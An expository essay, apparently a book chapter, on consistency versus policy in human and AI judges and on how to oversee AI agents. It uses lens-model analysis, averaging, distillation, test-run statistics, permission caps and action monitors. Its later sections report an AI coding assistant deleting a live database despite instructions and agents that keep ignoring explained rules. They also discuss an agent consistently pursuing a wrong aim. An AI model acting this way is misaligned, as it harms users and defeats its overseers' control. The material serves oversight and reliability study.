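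Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found a similar average gain, 0.07, over 52 tasks in which nobody gave the judges feedback. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and it was zero in medicine. They write that the formula was more accurate in 42 of the 52 tasks, but their own list of results shows 35 wins for the formula, six ties and 11 wins for the person.

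### When the formula is more accurate

The lens model equation gives the exact condition. Because a formula is perfectly consistent, its achievement is G·R_e. Subtracting the judge's achievement from this shows that the formula is more accurate when

G·R_e·(1 − R_s) > C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

Since 1 − R_s² equals (1 − R_s)(1 + R_s), dividing both sides by √(1 − R_s²) gives

G·R_e·√((1 − R_s)/(1 + R_s)) > C·√(1 − R_e²)

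The left side grows as the judge becomes less consistent, and the right side grows with C, the valid knowledge that the formula leaves out. With Karelaia and Hogarth's averages, the left side is 0.81 × 0.79 × 0.33, or 0.21, and the right side is 0.61 × C. The person would therefore do better than the formula only if C exceeded about 0.35, but C averaged 0.05.

Some judges are more accurate than the formula that would replace them. The most accurate judge in Szucko and Kleinmuntz's lie-detection study needed a C of 0.21 to beat the formula and had 0.37. Replacing that judge would have cut achievement from 0.43 to 0.30.

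Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient and fitted a formula to the averages. This time the formula was slightly worse than the averages themselves, which the condition explains.

| | G | R_s | C | C needed to beat the formula | Achievement | Formula's achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
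| Average of all 29 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so there was little left for the formula to improve. It had also preserved whatever the psychologists collectively knew that a weighted sum couldn't express, which raised C. Averaging helped more than modeling did, but it requires every psychologist to rate every patient.

### Random weights do nearly as well

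Dawes pointed out that these results don't by themselves show that judges have good policies and apply them badly. Any formula is perfectly consistent, so the fair test of a judge's weights is to compare them with weights that contain no expertise.

Dawes and Corrigan made that comparison for five sets of judgments in 1974. They put the cues on a common scale, made sure each counted in the right direction, and drew the weights at random 10,000 times. They also tried equal weights. The table shows each method's correlation with the truth.

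| Task | Judges | Judges' formulas | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

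Random weights were better than the judges' own in three of the five tasks, and equal weights were better in all of them. Even large changes to the weights in a weighted sum often change its results little. If two cues are unrelated, a formula that gives the first cue twice the weight of the second still correlates at 0.80 with one that does the reverse. So most of the gain from bootstrapping may come from using *any* sensible formula rather than from the judge's particular weights.

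Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, used random weights to isolate the effect of consistency. They studied 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a randomly weighted sum of the seven. In one version every candidate got the same random weights, and in the other each candidate got a new set. They simulated each version 10,000 times and compared the results with supervisors' later ratings of performance.

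| Company | Psychologists | New random weights for each candidate | Same random weights for all | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services firm | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Food retailer, 1980s | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Food retailer, 1990s | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The two random versions draw their weights from the same range and differ only in consistency, which doubled the accuracy. A single set of random weights was more accurate than the psychologists in 77% of simulations for the financial firm and in all simulations for the retailer.

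The comparison is a little unfair to the psychologists, though. Between 23 and 30 of them assessed the candidates in each set of data, and few saw enough people for Yu and Kuncel to analyze each psychologist separately. If one psychologist was stricter than another, that lowered the group's figure, even if each was perfectly consistent. The random formulas also still relied on the psychologists' expert judgment, because their inputs were the psychologists' ratings of the seven qualities.

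They also depended on human knowledge, because somebody had to know that leadership counts in a candidate's favor. Language models can't always be relied on to get even the direction of a cue right. In Laubrock's experiments, several models had negative matching because they treated signs of human writing as signs of AI. A formula fitted to such a model would make the same mistake more consistently than the model does.

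### What the formula leaves out

The psychologist Paul Meehl raised the best-known objection to formulas in 1954. A formula might predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict better. Rare facts like this settle a case by themselves, and they seldom appear among the recorded cues. Yu and Kuncel reply that such facts are rare by definition and that people think they have found one far too often, so over many cases the exceptions that judges make tend to do more harm than good. That is a fair reply about average accuracy, but a single error can still be very expensive. For example, a shop's agent could approve a $50,000 refund because nobody included the amount in the formula.

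A formula can also fail because the analyst gave it the wrong shape. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and found that 77% of the officers were more accurate than their formulas. Some of the financial ratios in the task had a few extreme values, which distort a regression. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios and fitted the formulas again, 72% of the *formulas* were more accurate than the officers, as Dawes recounts. Neither the officers nor their predictions had changed. (The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, was more accurate than 31 of the 43.)

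Most published comparisons also test a formula on the same cases that the analyst used to fit it. This matters less than it would for a formula fitted to outcomes, because the judge's random errors are unrelated to the truth. But if the judge used information that the analyst didn't record, a formula with many cues and few cases will pick up some of that information by chance and look more accurate than it would be on new cases. Karelaia and Hogarth say that only tests on new cases can settle whether a formula is better.

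Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients, about 86 people, and tested them on the rest. Of these formulas, 72% were still more accurate than the psychologists they modeled. At one hospital, the formulas beat all 29 psychologists when Goldberg fitted and tested them on the same 200 patients. When he fitted them to 33 patients and tested them on the other 167, they beat 62% of the psychologists, and the average gain fell from 0.05 to 0.01.

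If outcomes are available, it is usually better to fit a formula to them. Goldberg recommended modeling the judge only when they aren't, and in his data a simple formula based on earlier diagnoses reached 0.44. The lender from the earlier example has 400 files with known repayments. A formula fitted to its agent's predictions would raise achievement from 0.40 to 0.56 but would still give missed payments too little weight. One fitted to the repayments would reach about 0.70. With less data the choice is harder. Dawes estimated that a regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights are more accurate than equal ones.

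### Averaging and voting

Averaging an AI agent's runs reduces noise without discarding any of its policy. Take the judge whose judgments were 50% linear policy, 30% systematic policy that the regression missed, and 20% noise. The average of k runs keeps the first two parts and cuts the noise to 0.2/k, so

R_s = √(0.5 / (0.8 + 0.2/k))

Five runs raise R_s from 0.71 to 0.77, and more runs can't raise it above 0.79. A fitted formula has an R_s of 1, partly because it discards the missed policy. Whether discarding it is worthwhile depends on how well the missed policy predicts the criterion. In the next table, the formula's achievement is 0.60. A "useful" missed policy correlates at 0.5 with the criterion, and a "worthless" one doesn't correlate with it at all.

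| Method | R_s | Achievement if the missed policy is worthless | Achievement if it is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Average of five runs | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Average of unlimited runs | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Formula fitted to the runs | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The formula does much better than averaging if the agent was reacting to something irrelevant, such as a customer's tone, and much worse if the agent had noticed something the analyst hadn't. Averaging is safer because it helps in both cases, but for this judge it can't improve achievement by more than 12%. Five runs give about three-quarters of that improvement and cost five times as much as one.

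For yes-or-no decisions, a majority vote is the equivalent of averaging. It makes an agent more likely to give the answer it already gives most often. A vote of five runs raises a 60% chance of getting a case right to 68%, but lowers a 40% chance to 32%.

This severely limits what voting can do for agents whose errors are concentrated in certain tasks. GPT-6 Astra's results on ShellBench imply that it passed exactly two of its three attempts on 14.8% of tasks. A majority vote would therefore have passed 63.6% of tasks, about one percentage point more than a single attempt. Voting could do better where the failed attempts disagree, since the right answer might then win with fewer votes. But many of these tasks, such as planning a trip, have no single answer to vote on.

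Repeating identical runs can't remove an error that comes back every time, as in the running-total experiment, but changing something irrelevant between runs can help. For example, when an AI judge compares two answers, its verdict may depend on which one comes first. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities cancels that effect, since each answer takes each position once. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tried this on eight models, using two calls per comparison instead of one, and found that accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. Averaging like this works only for influences that somebody has thought of. The refund shop could rewrite each email in several tones and average the decisions, but only if it suspected that tone mattered.

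### Training a model to give verdicts

The nearest AI equivalent of a psychologist's formula is *distillation*, which means training a small model to reproduce a larger one's answers. The small model can learn curves, exceptions and responses to wording, so it keeps more of the original policy than a weighted sum would, including parts that an analyst would rather lose. Random slips in the larger model's answers tend to cancel out if there are enough examples, as they do in a regression.

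*Typed decision models* take a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer, without writing any text. Most are language models that a company has retrained for this purpose. Lukassen and colleagues tested the eight typed decision models mentioned above and seven ordinary language models as judges of which of two answers was better. They sent 972 comparisons to every judge twice to measure repeatability. They then changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict and counted how many more verdicts changed than on a plain repeat.

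Two of the eight, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are retrained versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the ordinary judges. The table shows their results on questions from real users.

| Judge | Same verdict when asked again | Accuracy | Extra verdicts changed by a claim that most people prefer the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 91% | 72% | 6 in 100 |
| Perplexity Decider | 100% | 75% | 26 in 100 |
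| Clef | 100% | 75% | 27 in 100 |

The retrained models were perfectly repeatable and slightly more accurate, but much easier to sway. The companies haven't published their training data, and nothing suggests that they trained the models to copy Qwen's verdicts, so this is only a loose parallel to modeling a judge. The repeatability may not come from the retraining, since any model that reports its probabilities directly skips random sampling.

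Models that repeat their verdicts may still not apply one rule to every case. All eight changed some verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Changing only the layout of the request changed about 5% of verdicts. Solar Decide, the least repeatable of the eight, gave a different verdict on about one in ten of the user questions when asked again. It also showed the fewest clear biases, but Lukassen and colleagues warn against taking this as a strength, because its noise made biases harder to detect.

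The strongest argument for these models is their price. A typical one cost 1/37 as much per verdict as a typical 2026 language model and took about a sixth of the time, so a company using one could afford to test it far more thoroughly.

### Moving the rule into code

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, so an agent already consists partly of ordinary code. Developers can choose which steps to give to the model and which to the harness, and the harness will apply a fixed rule every time.

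Two experiments from earlier sections indicate how much fixed code could help. In the button game, Gemma2 usually calculated the right button but pressed a different one. Code that pressed the button with the highest calculated score would have been right in about 87% of decisions. In the poker study, telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to apply its rule mechanically only halved the rate of errors in applying it. A program would have eliminated those errors, but would not have helped with hands where Haiku had misjudged its chance of winning.

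The agent can also write the program itself. Suppose the shop asks its careless agent to turn the refund policy into code once, instead of deciding every request, and there is a one-in-five chance that the agent leaves out the clause about broken goods. The program then has a four-in-five chance of getting all 100 requests right and a one-in-five chance of getting only 80 right, for an average of 96. A slip that would have affected one customer can now affect everyone with broken goods. But the shop can test the program on a handful of old cases before using it, and a missing clause will show up every time. Yu and Kuncel similarly suggest letting human experts choose their own weights and having a computer apply them.

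Code needs inputs, and in most real tasks somebody still has to read the photograph or the email. Dawes thought this division of labor was right because experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. His best example is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. They scored several features on each slide and then rated the overall severity. The severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the feature scores predicted survival when Einhorn combined them in a regression.

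Better weights, not consistency, explain that improvement. Einhorn fitted the regression to the survival times, whereas in Kaufmann and Wittmann's list, formulas fitted to the pathologists' own ratings did no better than the pathologists. The pathologists' weights were wrong, so applying them consistently didn't help. Better weights may also explain much of Cao and colleagues' gain from reweighting AI judges' attribute scores. Moving a rule into code removes lapses, but a large gain in accuracy may come from improving the rule at the same time.

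### Writing out the steps

Developers can also ask the model to reason before it answers. Reasoning greatly extended the running totals that models could complete, and it brought their moves closer to their estimated beliefs in the grid experiment. But the model still carries out every step itself, and it writes more text, which gives random sampling more chances to make two runs diverge.

In Lukassen and colleagues' study, writing an explanation before each verdict may have improved some judges' policy while making it less repeatable. The five ordinary language models from 2026 wrote such explanations. On the user questions, they repeated their verdicts between 91% and 98% of the time, while six of the eight typed decision models did so more than 99.7% of the time. But these language models hardly reacted to the order of the answers or to claims about what most people preferred. The two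 kinds of judge also differ in training, in the form of the request and in how they report a verdict, so the comparison can't show that the explanations caused these differences.

### A wrong policy that many judges share

All of these methods reduce variation around a policy, but some leave the policy itself unchanged, which can leave a serious flaw in place. In one set of questions, Lukassen and colleagues had typed decision models choose between two answers that both reached the right result, one of which was clearer. A typical model picked the clearer answer 99% of the time, but only 42% of the time when that answer had an emotional tone, such as angry or cheerful. Most of these models gave the same verdict every time, so asking them again would have changed almost nothing.

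Invented citations had a similar effect on the user questions. Accuracy was normally 66%, but it fell to 41% when the better answer contained a made-up citation and rose to 81% when the worse one did. The models seem to have penalized whichever answer contained the citation. A test that put made-up citations only in the worse answers would have made the models look good at spotting poor answers.

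A panel of different judges would not have helped much either. Averaging helped the psychologists in Goldberg's study because they made partly different mistakes, but the typed decision models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. Under the emotional rewrites, the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in whether a language model changed its verdict, so some rewrites changed nearly every model's verdict and others changed almost none.

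Some of these changed verdicts may have been reasonable. An older model, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote the emotional versions and may also have made the answers less clear. Some of the invented citations were implausible, and a careful human judge might also have marked an answer down for including one. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human verdicts on the same rewritten answers could show whether the models were wrong to change their verdicts.

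## What the split means for oversight

Overseers seldom know in advance whether an agent has a rule wrong or applies the right one unevenly, so they need tests for both.

### Finding a rule the agent has wrong

The refund agent that doesn't know the rule refuses every late request for broken goods, so one such request is enough to reveal the problem, but the hard part is thinking of it. A random sample of 14 of the shop's usual requests has about a 95% chance of including one. If the missing clause affected only one request in 200, the shop would need about 600 random requests for the same chance, or a single request written to test that clause. It therefore makes sense to base test cases on the policy, with at least one for every clause and one for every pair of clauses that interact, as lateness and breakage do. When the agent sets an amount, the most informative cases are those whose cues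 suggest different amounts, such as a cheap item that is smashed or an expensive one with a scratch.

The shop can then correct the instructions once, for every copy of the agent, and run the same cases again. The rerun matters because an agent may keep ignoring a rule after someone explains it, as some models seemed to do when researchers told them how much weight a bank had given to an applicant's sex.

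A fixed set of failures is easier to correct than a changing one, as Rabanser and colleagues argue, but only after somebody has found the failures. Until then, an agent that wrongly refuses one customer will refuse every customer in the same position, and appealing to the same agent will produce the same answer.

### How many runs it takes

Random mistakes require more patience. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, it gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that a clean test leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%, which gives

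p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 20 runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs per task, which is enough to compare models over many tasks but gives very little information about any single task. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 runs if none of them fails, or about 470 if one does.

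These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred repeats of one request measure how reliably the agent handles that request, but they can't reveal that it lacks a rule for another kind of request. Spreading the runs over a few tasks helps, but still provides less information than 300 independent runs would. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 15 attempts at each of 20 tasks, and that attempts at the same task correlate at 0.62, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ShellBench. Those runs would measure the agent's average failure rate about as precisely as one attempt at each of 31 different tasks.

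The results also go out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt the methods that engineers use for machinery, and warn that evidence about one configuration may not hold after a change to the prompt, the model, a tool or the workflow. They recommend retesting whatever the change affects. To reduce the number of runs needed, they suggest accelerated testing, in which engineers deliberately create conditions that make failures likely. For an agent, these might include ambiguous instructions, tools that time out and corrupted memory. This helps testers find failures sooner, but it doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

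### Limiting what one bad run can do

Testing can miss rare failures that are too expensive to ignore. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. An agent that wrongly pays out $20 on 5% of requests loses an average of $1 per request. One that wrongly pays out $50,000 on one request in 2,000 loses an average of $25 per request, yet it has an 86% chance of completing a 300-run test without making that mistake.

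The shop can deal with this by limiting what the agent can do. In one of the example policies that Rabanser and colleagues give for an airline's agent, a supervisor must approve any refund above $500. A cap like this works whether the cause is a lapse or a wrong rule, so the shop doesn't have to know which. Pan and colleagues also recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, making transactions reversible where possible, and requiring a person to confirm the most consequential ones.

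Irreversible actions are a particular problem for an erratic agent. Hägele and colleagues point out that noise usually accumulates over a run unless something corrects it, and that averaging several attempts is impractical when nobody can reset the world between them. The shop can't send a payment five times and keep the average, but it can have the agent propose the payment five times before sending the money once.

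The remaining safeguard is a check on each action before it takes effect. Pan and colleagues would put this check in separate software that the agent can't alter or switch off. Fixed rules block clearly forbidden actions, and a monitor looks for sequences of ordinary steps that together don't fit the task. Depending on the severity, the response ranges from keeping a fuller record to pausing, asking a person, blocking the action or isolating the system.

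As an agent improves, a larger share of the alarms raised by checks on its actions are false. Suppose a check catches 95% of bad actions and wrongly stops 2% of good ones. If 1% of the agent's actions are bad, about two-thirds of the alarms are false. If the agent improves until only 0.1% are bad, 95% of the alarms are false, and reviewers will probably start approving the flagged actions without examining them carefully. This is a reason to reserve human confirmation for actions that would do serious harm.

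### Agreement between runs as an alarm

An overseer could also run an agent several times on each task and bring in a person when the runs disagree. This requires no answer key, so it works on live tasks as well as on tests, provided the agent can rehearse its actions without carrying them out.

It is hard to decide what counts as disagreement between runs, because runs that have diverged face different situations, and their fifth actions may respond to different problems. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore compare only actions that different runs took in the same situation. They run the agent ten times and, for each situation that at least two runs reached, calculate the share of pairs of runs that chose the same action. In one household task, five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs agreed, for a score of 0.44.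 Later in the task, all ten runs chose the same actions. The overall score gives more weight to situations that more runs reached, and a situation that only one run reached counts as zero.

Ma and colleagues tested the score on three models and three sets of tasks. They counted a task as a success if at least half of its runs succeeded. The table gives the AUC, here the chance that a successful task scores higher than a failed one, averaged over the models. The last column is for Yagubyan's measure of how similar the details of each tool call are, the best of the earlier measures.

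| Tasks | Agreement in the same situation | Agent's stated confidence | Similarity of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Using apps (AppWorld) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

An AUC of 0.81 is good enough for deciding which tasks a person should look at first. The result for household chores may overstate how well the method works, because failed tasks there averaged 46 to 48 steps and the limit was 50. An overseer could have spotted many of them by their length alone. On the shopping tasks, nearly every run searched, clicked on a product, chose options and bought it, so failed runs resembled one another too. Some tasks that the agent never completed had high agreement. Ma and colleagues warn against using agreement alone to authorize consequential actions.

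*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* found a weaker signal, with AUCs from 0.62 to 0.78 for the four models it tested. In a smaller comparison of three of those models, their stated confidence was almost useless (0.48 to 0.55), which conflicts with Ma and colleagues' finding. The studies used different models and tasks, so an overseer would have to test stated confidence on the agent it oversees before relying on it.

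The same study tested a rule that accepted an answer only when three runs agreed. The rule raised accuracy to about 88% for three of the models, but they answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. It hardly changed Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have got about 37 of the 200 questions wrong in a single run. The rule would have sent 76 questions to a person, including roughly 22 of those 37, and accepted the other 15 because all three runs gave the same wrong answer. According to the study, such a filter may also hold back rare kinds of question, or questions in less common languages, more often than others. A company that looked only at the accepted answers would then miss how badly its agent served the users who asked those questions.

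Consistent answers are least trustworthy on hard questions, where about 60% of them were wrong even after allowing for marking mistakes. But the study defined hard questions as those on which the four models averaged below 40%, so most answers to them had to be wrong. Under more lenient marking, consistent behavior was more accurate than inconsistent behavior for all four models, by 9 to 16 percentage points. Consistency on a hard question is therefore still evidence, though weak, that the answer is right.

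### When an agent checks its own work

Many developers have an agent review its own output before it acts. If the careless refund agent decided all 100 requests again and flagged every decision that changed, it would flag about 16 of its 20 mistakes and about 16 of its 80 correct decisions. The agent that lacks the rule about broken goods would repeat all its decisions and flag nothing.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured how often a model's review agrees with its own earlier work. They asked each of ten models from five companies to produce something with a particular property, then asked the same model whether its output had that property. For example, a model might rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then answer the new question. If it chose another option, it had contradicted itself, whichever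 answer was correct.

They then compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models whose answers were more consistent also repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for medical exam scores. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a rise of 0.2 went with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

This evidence is suggestive but weak, because it comes from only ten models. The relationship held across models but not within them, so a model's agreement with itself about a medical concept didn't predict how often it made mistakes on that concept. The relationship also became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig removed one of their 12 tests, which involved right answers with incomplete reasoning. They acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate self-consistency from a tendency to say yes. The study also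 doesn't directly show that self-review fails, because they measured whether models made the mistakes, not whether a review would have caught them.

The split gives overseers a reason not to choose a reviewing agent for the consistency of its judgments. A useful reviewer makes different mistakes from the agent it reviews. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so an overseer can't multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will miss a problem. If an agent and its reviewer each miss 10% of problems, together they miss 1% only if their misses are unrelated, and they still miss 10% if they miss the same ones.

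### When a reviewer and an agent disagree

A human reviewer brings their own noise as well as their own knowledge. The two-person version of the lens model equation can be used to estimate how much disagreement to expect from noise alone. In this version, agreement is roughly G times the product of the two consistencies. Suppose the reviewer's and the agent's policies are nearly identical, with a G of 0.98, and their consistencies are 0.80 and 0.85. Their judgments then correlate at only 0.67. If each approves half of all cases and their underlying scores follow a bell curve, they give different verdicts on about 27 cases in 100. If both were perfectly consistent, they would differ on about six.

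Retraining the agent on the reviewer's decisions would be a mistake, because those decisions contain the reviewer's lapses as well as the reviewer's policy. Even a perfectly consistent agent would reach a correlation of only 0.78 with this reviewer. A manager who saw 27 disagreements in every 100 cases might well conclude that the agent was pursuing something other than what the company wanted, and might then retrain it on those decisions.

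Two perfectly consistent judges with a G of 0.67 would disagree just as often, but because their policies differed. To tell these situations apart, the company can have the reviewer and the agent each judge some of the same cases twice. If the regressions capture their whole policies, the reviewer's repeated judgments will correlate at 0.64 and the agent's at 0.72, the squares of their consistencies. Dividing 0.67 by the square root of 0.64 × 0.72 gives back the 0.98. The reviewer must not recognize the repeats, which is easier to arrange for refund requests than for memorable cases.

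Berndt Brehmer trained pairs of people to use different rules and then asked them to agree on new cases. Their rules moved closer together, but they kept disagreeing because they dropped their old rules faster than they took up a shared one, which made them less consistent. Doherty and colleagues write that showing people how much weight they give each cue has helped them resolve disagreements. A company could do the same for a reviewer and an agent by putting their fitted weights side by side.

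A G of 0.98 doesn't guarantee that an agent and its reviewer weight the cues the same way. The damage-claims agent reached 0.98 when price and damage rose together, even though it gave damage half its proper weight. A reviewer with the right weights would have agreed with it on most ordinary claims, and the difference would have shown only on cheap items with heavy damage. Overseers therefore need test cases in which the cues don't rise and fall together, even when results on ordinary cases look reassuring.

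### Thresholds, accidents and wrong aims

Rabanser and colleagues think the standard should rise with an agent's autonomy. A programmer who reviews an assistant's suggestions can discard the bad ones, but a customer-service agent's decision takes effect at once. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own. They suggest that an organization could set minimum levels of consistency and safety for moving an agent from a supervised pilot into full use, much as aviation requires certification.

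The principle is sound, but their measure of outcome consistency shouldn't be the only threshold, because it gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails the same customers. A better requirement would limit the failure rate separately for each important kind of case, with a stricter limit where the harm is greater or where nobody reviews the decision. Showing that an agent meets a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure for each kind of case, and a company that can't do that much testing has a good reason to keep a person involved.

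If Hägele and colleagues are right that advanced AI will fail more through accidents than through the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, overseers should put most of their effort into containment, recovery and learning from incidents, as chemical plant operators do.

The opposing view is that systematic errors will matter more as agents gain power, even if they become rarer. One argument for it is that systematic errors add up with every decision an agent makes, whereas random errors partly cancel. For example, an agent might underpay every claim by 50 cents, on top of a random error of about $10 per claim. After 100 claims, the random errors typically add up to about $100 and the systematic error to $50. After 10,000 claims, the random errors add up to about $1,000 and the systematic error to $5,000.

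Hägele and colleagues concede much of this. They divide bias into the model's failure to meet its training objective and the gap between that objective and what people wanted. They expect greater capability to reduce the model's failures and its variance, but it does not fix a badly chosen objective. This gap hardly arose in their own tasks because those had clear right answers. They worry that the gap would come to account for most of the error where developers specify the objective poorly, and they conclude that research on badly specified goals becomes relatively more important.

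Some errors never cancel, so the arithmetic doesn't settle the matter either. Rabanser and colleagues mention an incident in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and no later mistake in the other direction makes up for that.

Investigators could learn which kind of failure it was by replaying the incident. They would restore a copy of the system to its state just before the deletion and run the agent forward 100 times. If it deleted the database in three runs, the incident was an accident in Hägele and colleagues' sense. If it did so in 90, deletion was part of its policy. That still wouldn't prove a wrong aim, since the agent might have misunderstood what the command did. Many of GPT-6 Astra's failures on ShellBench also recurred on every attempt, and a failure such as leaving out a file name doesn't suggest a hidden goal. The case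 for a wrong aim would be strong if harmful actions recurred on replay, survived changes of wording, and served the same end in different situations.

To decide which problem deserves more attention, researchers would need to know what share of the harm, not just of the errors, comes from repeatable failures, and whether that share grows as agents become more capable. Consistency thresholds would have support if, among equally accurate agents, the more consistent ones caused fewer serious incidents per thousand tasks. Companies would have to keep records to provide either kind of evidence. Pan and colleagues note that published incidents rarely come with a count of the tasks attempted, which is needed to calculate incident rates. They recommend logging each agent's configuration, tool calls, permissions and outcomes in enough detail to reconstruct what happened. Replays would also require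 a copy of the agent's surroundings, saved before each consequential action.

### A steadier agent with the wrong aim

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score well on consistency while pursuing goals that its user doesn't share. Making such an agent more consistent makes it better at pursuing those goals, because small errors are less likely to stop it from finishing a long plan. Unreliability currently provides crude protection against harmful plans, and the methods that make agents more useful also remove that protection.

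Ordinary measures of accuracy may not reveal the danger. Suppose the shop's agent has learned to pay the customers who are most likely to complain, rather than those who are owed the most. Its policy has a matching of 0.95 with the likelihood of complaint. It also has a matching of 0.50 with the amount owed, because people with larger losses complain more. For simplicity, assume that the cues predict both quantities perfectly.

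| Agent's consistency (R_s) | Correlation with likelihood of complaint | Correlation with amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Improving consistency raises both correlations by the same proportion. A manager who tracks only the amounts owed would see the agent's accuracy rise by more than half, and might raise the agent's payment limit as a result. But G stays at 0.50 throughout, so the shop should check the agent's matching before it pays for more consistency.
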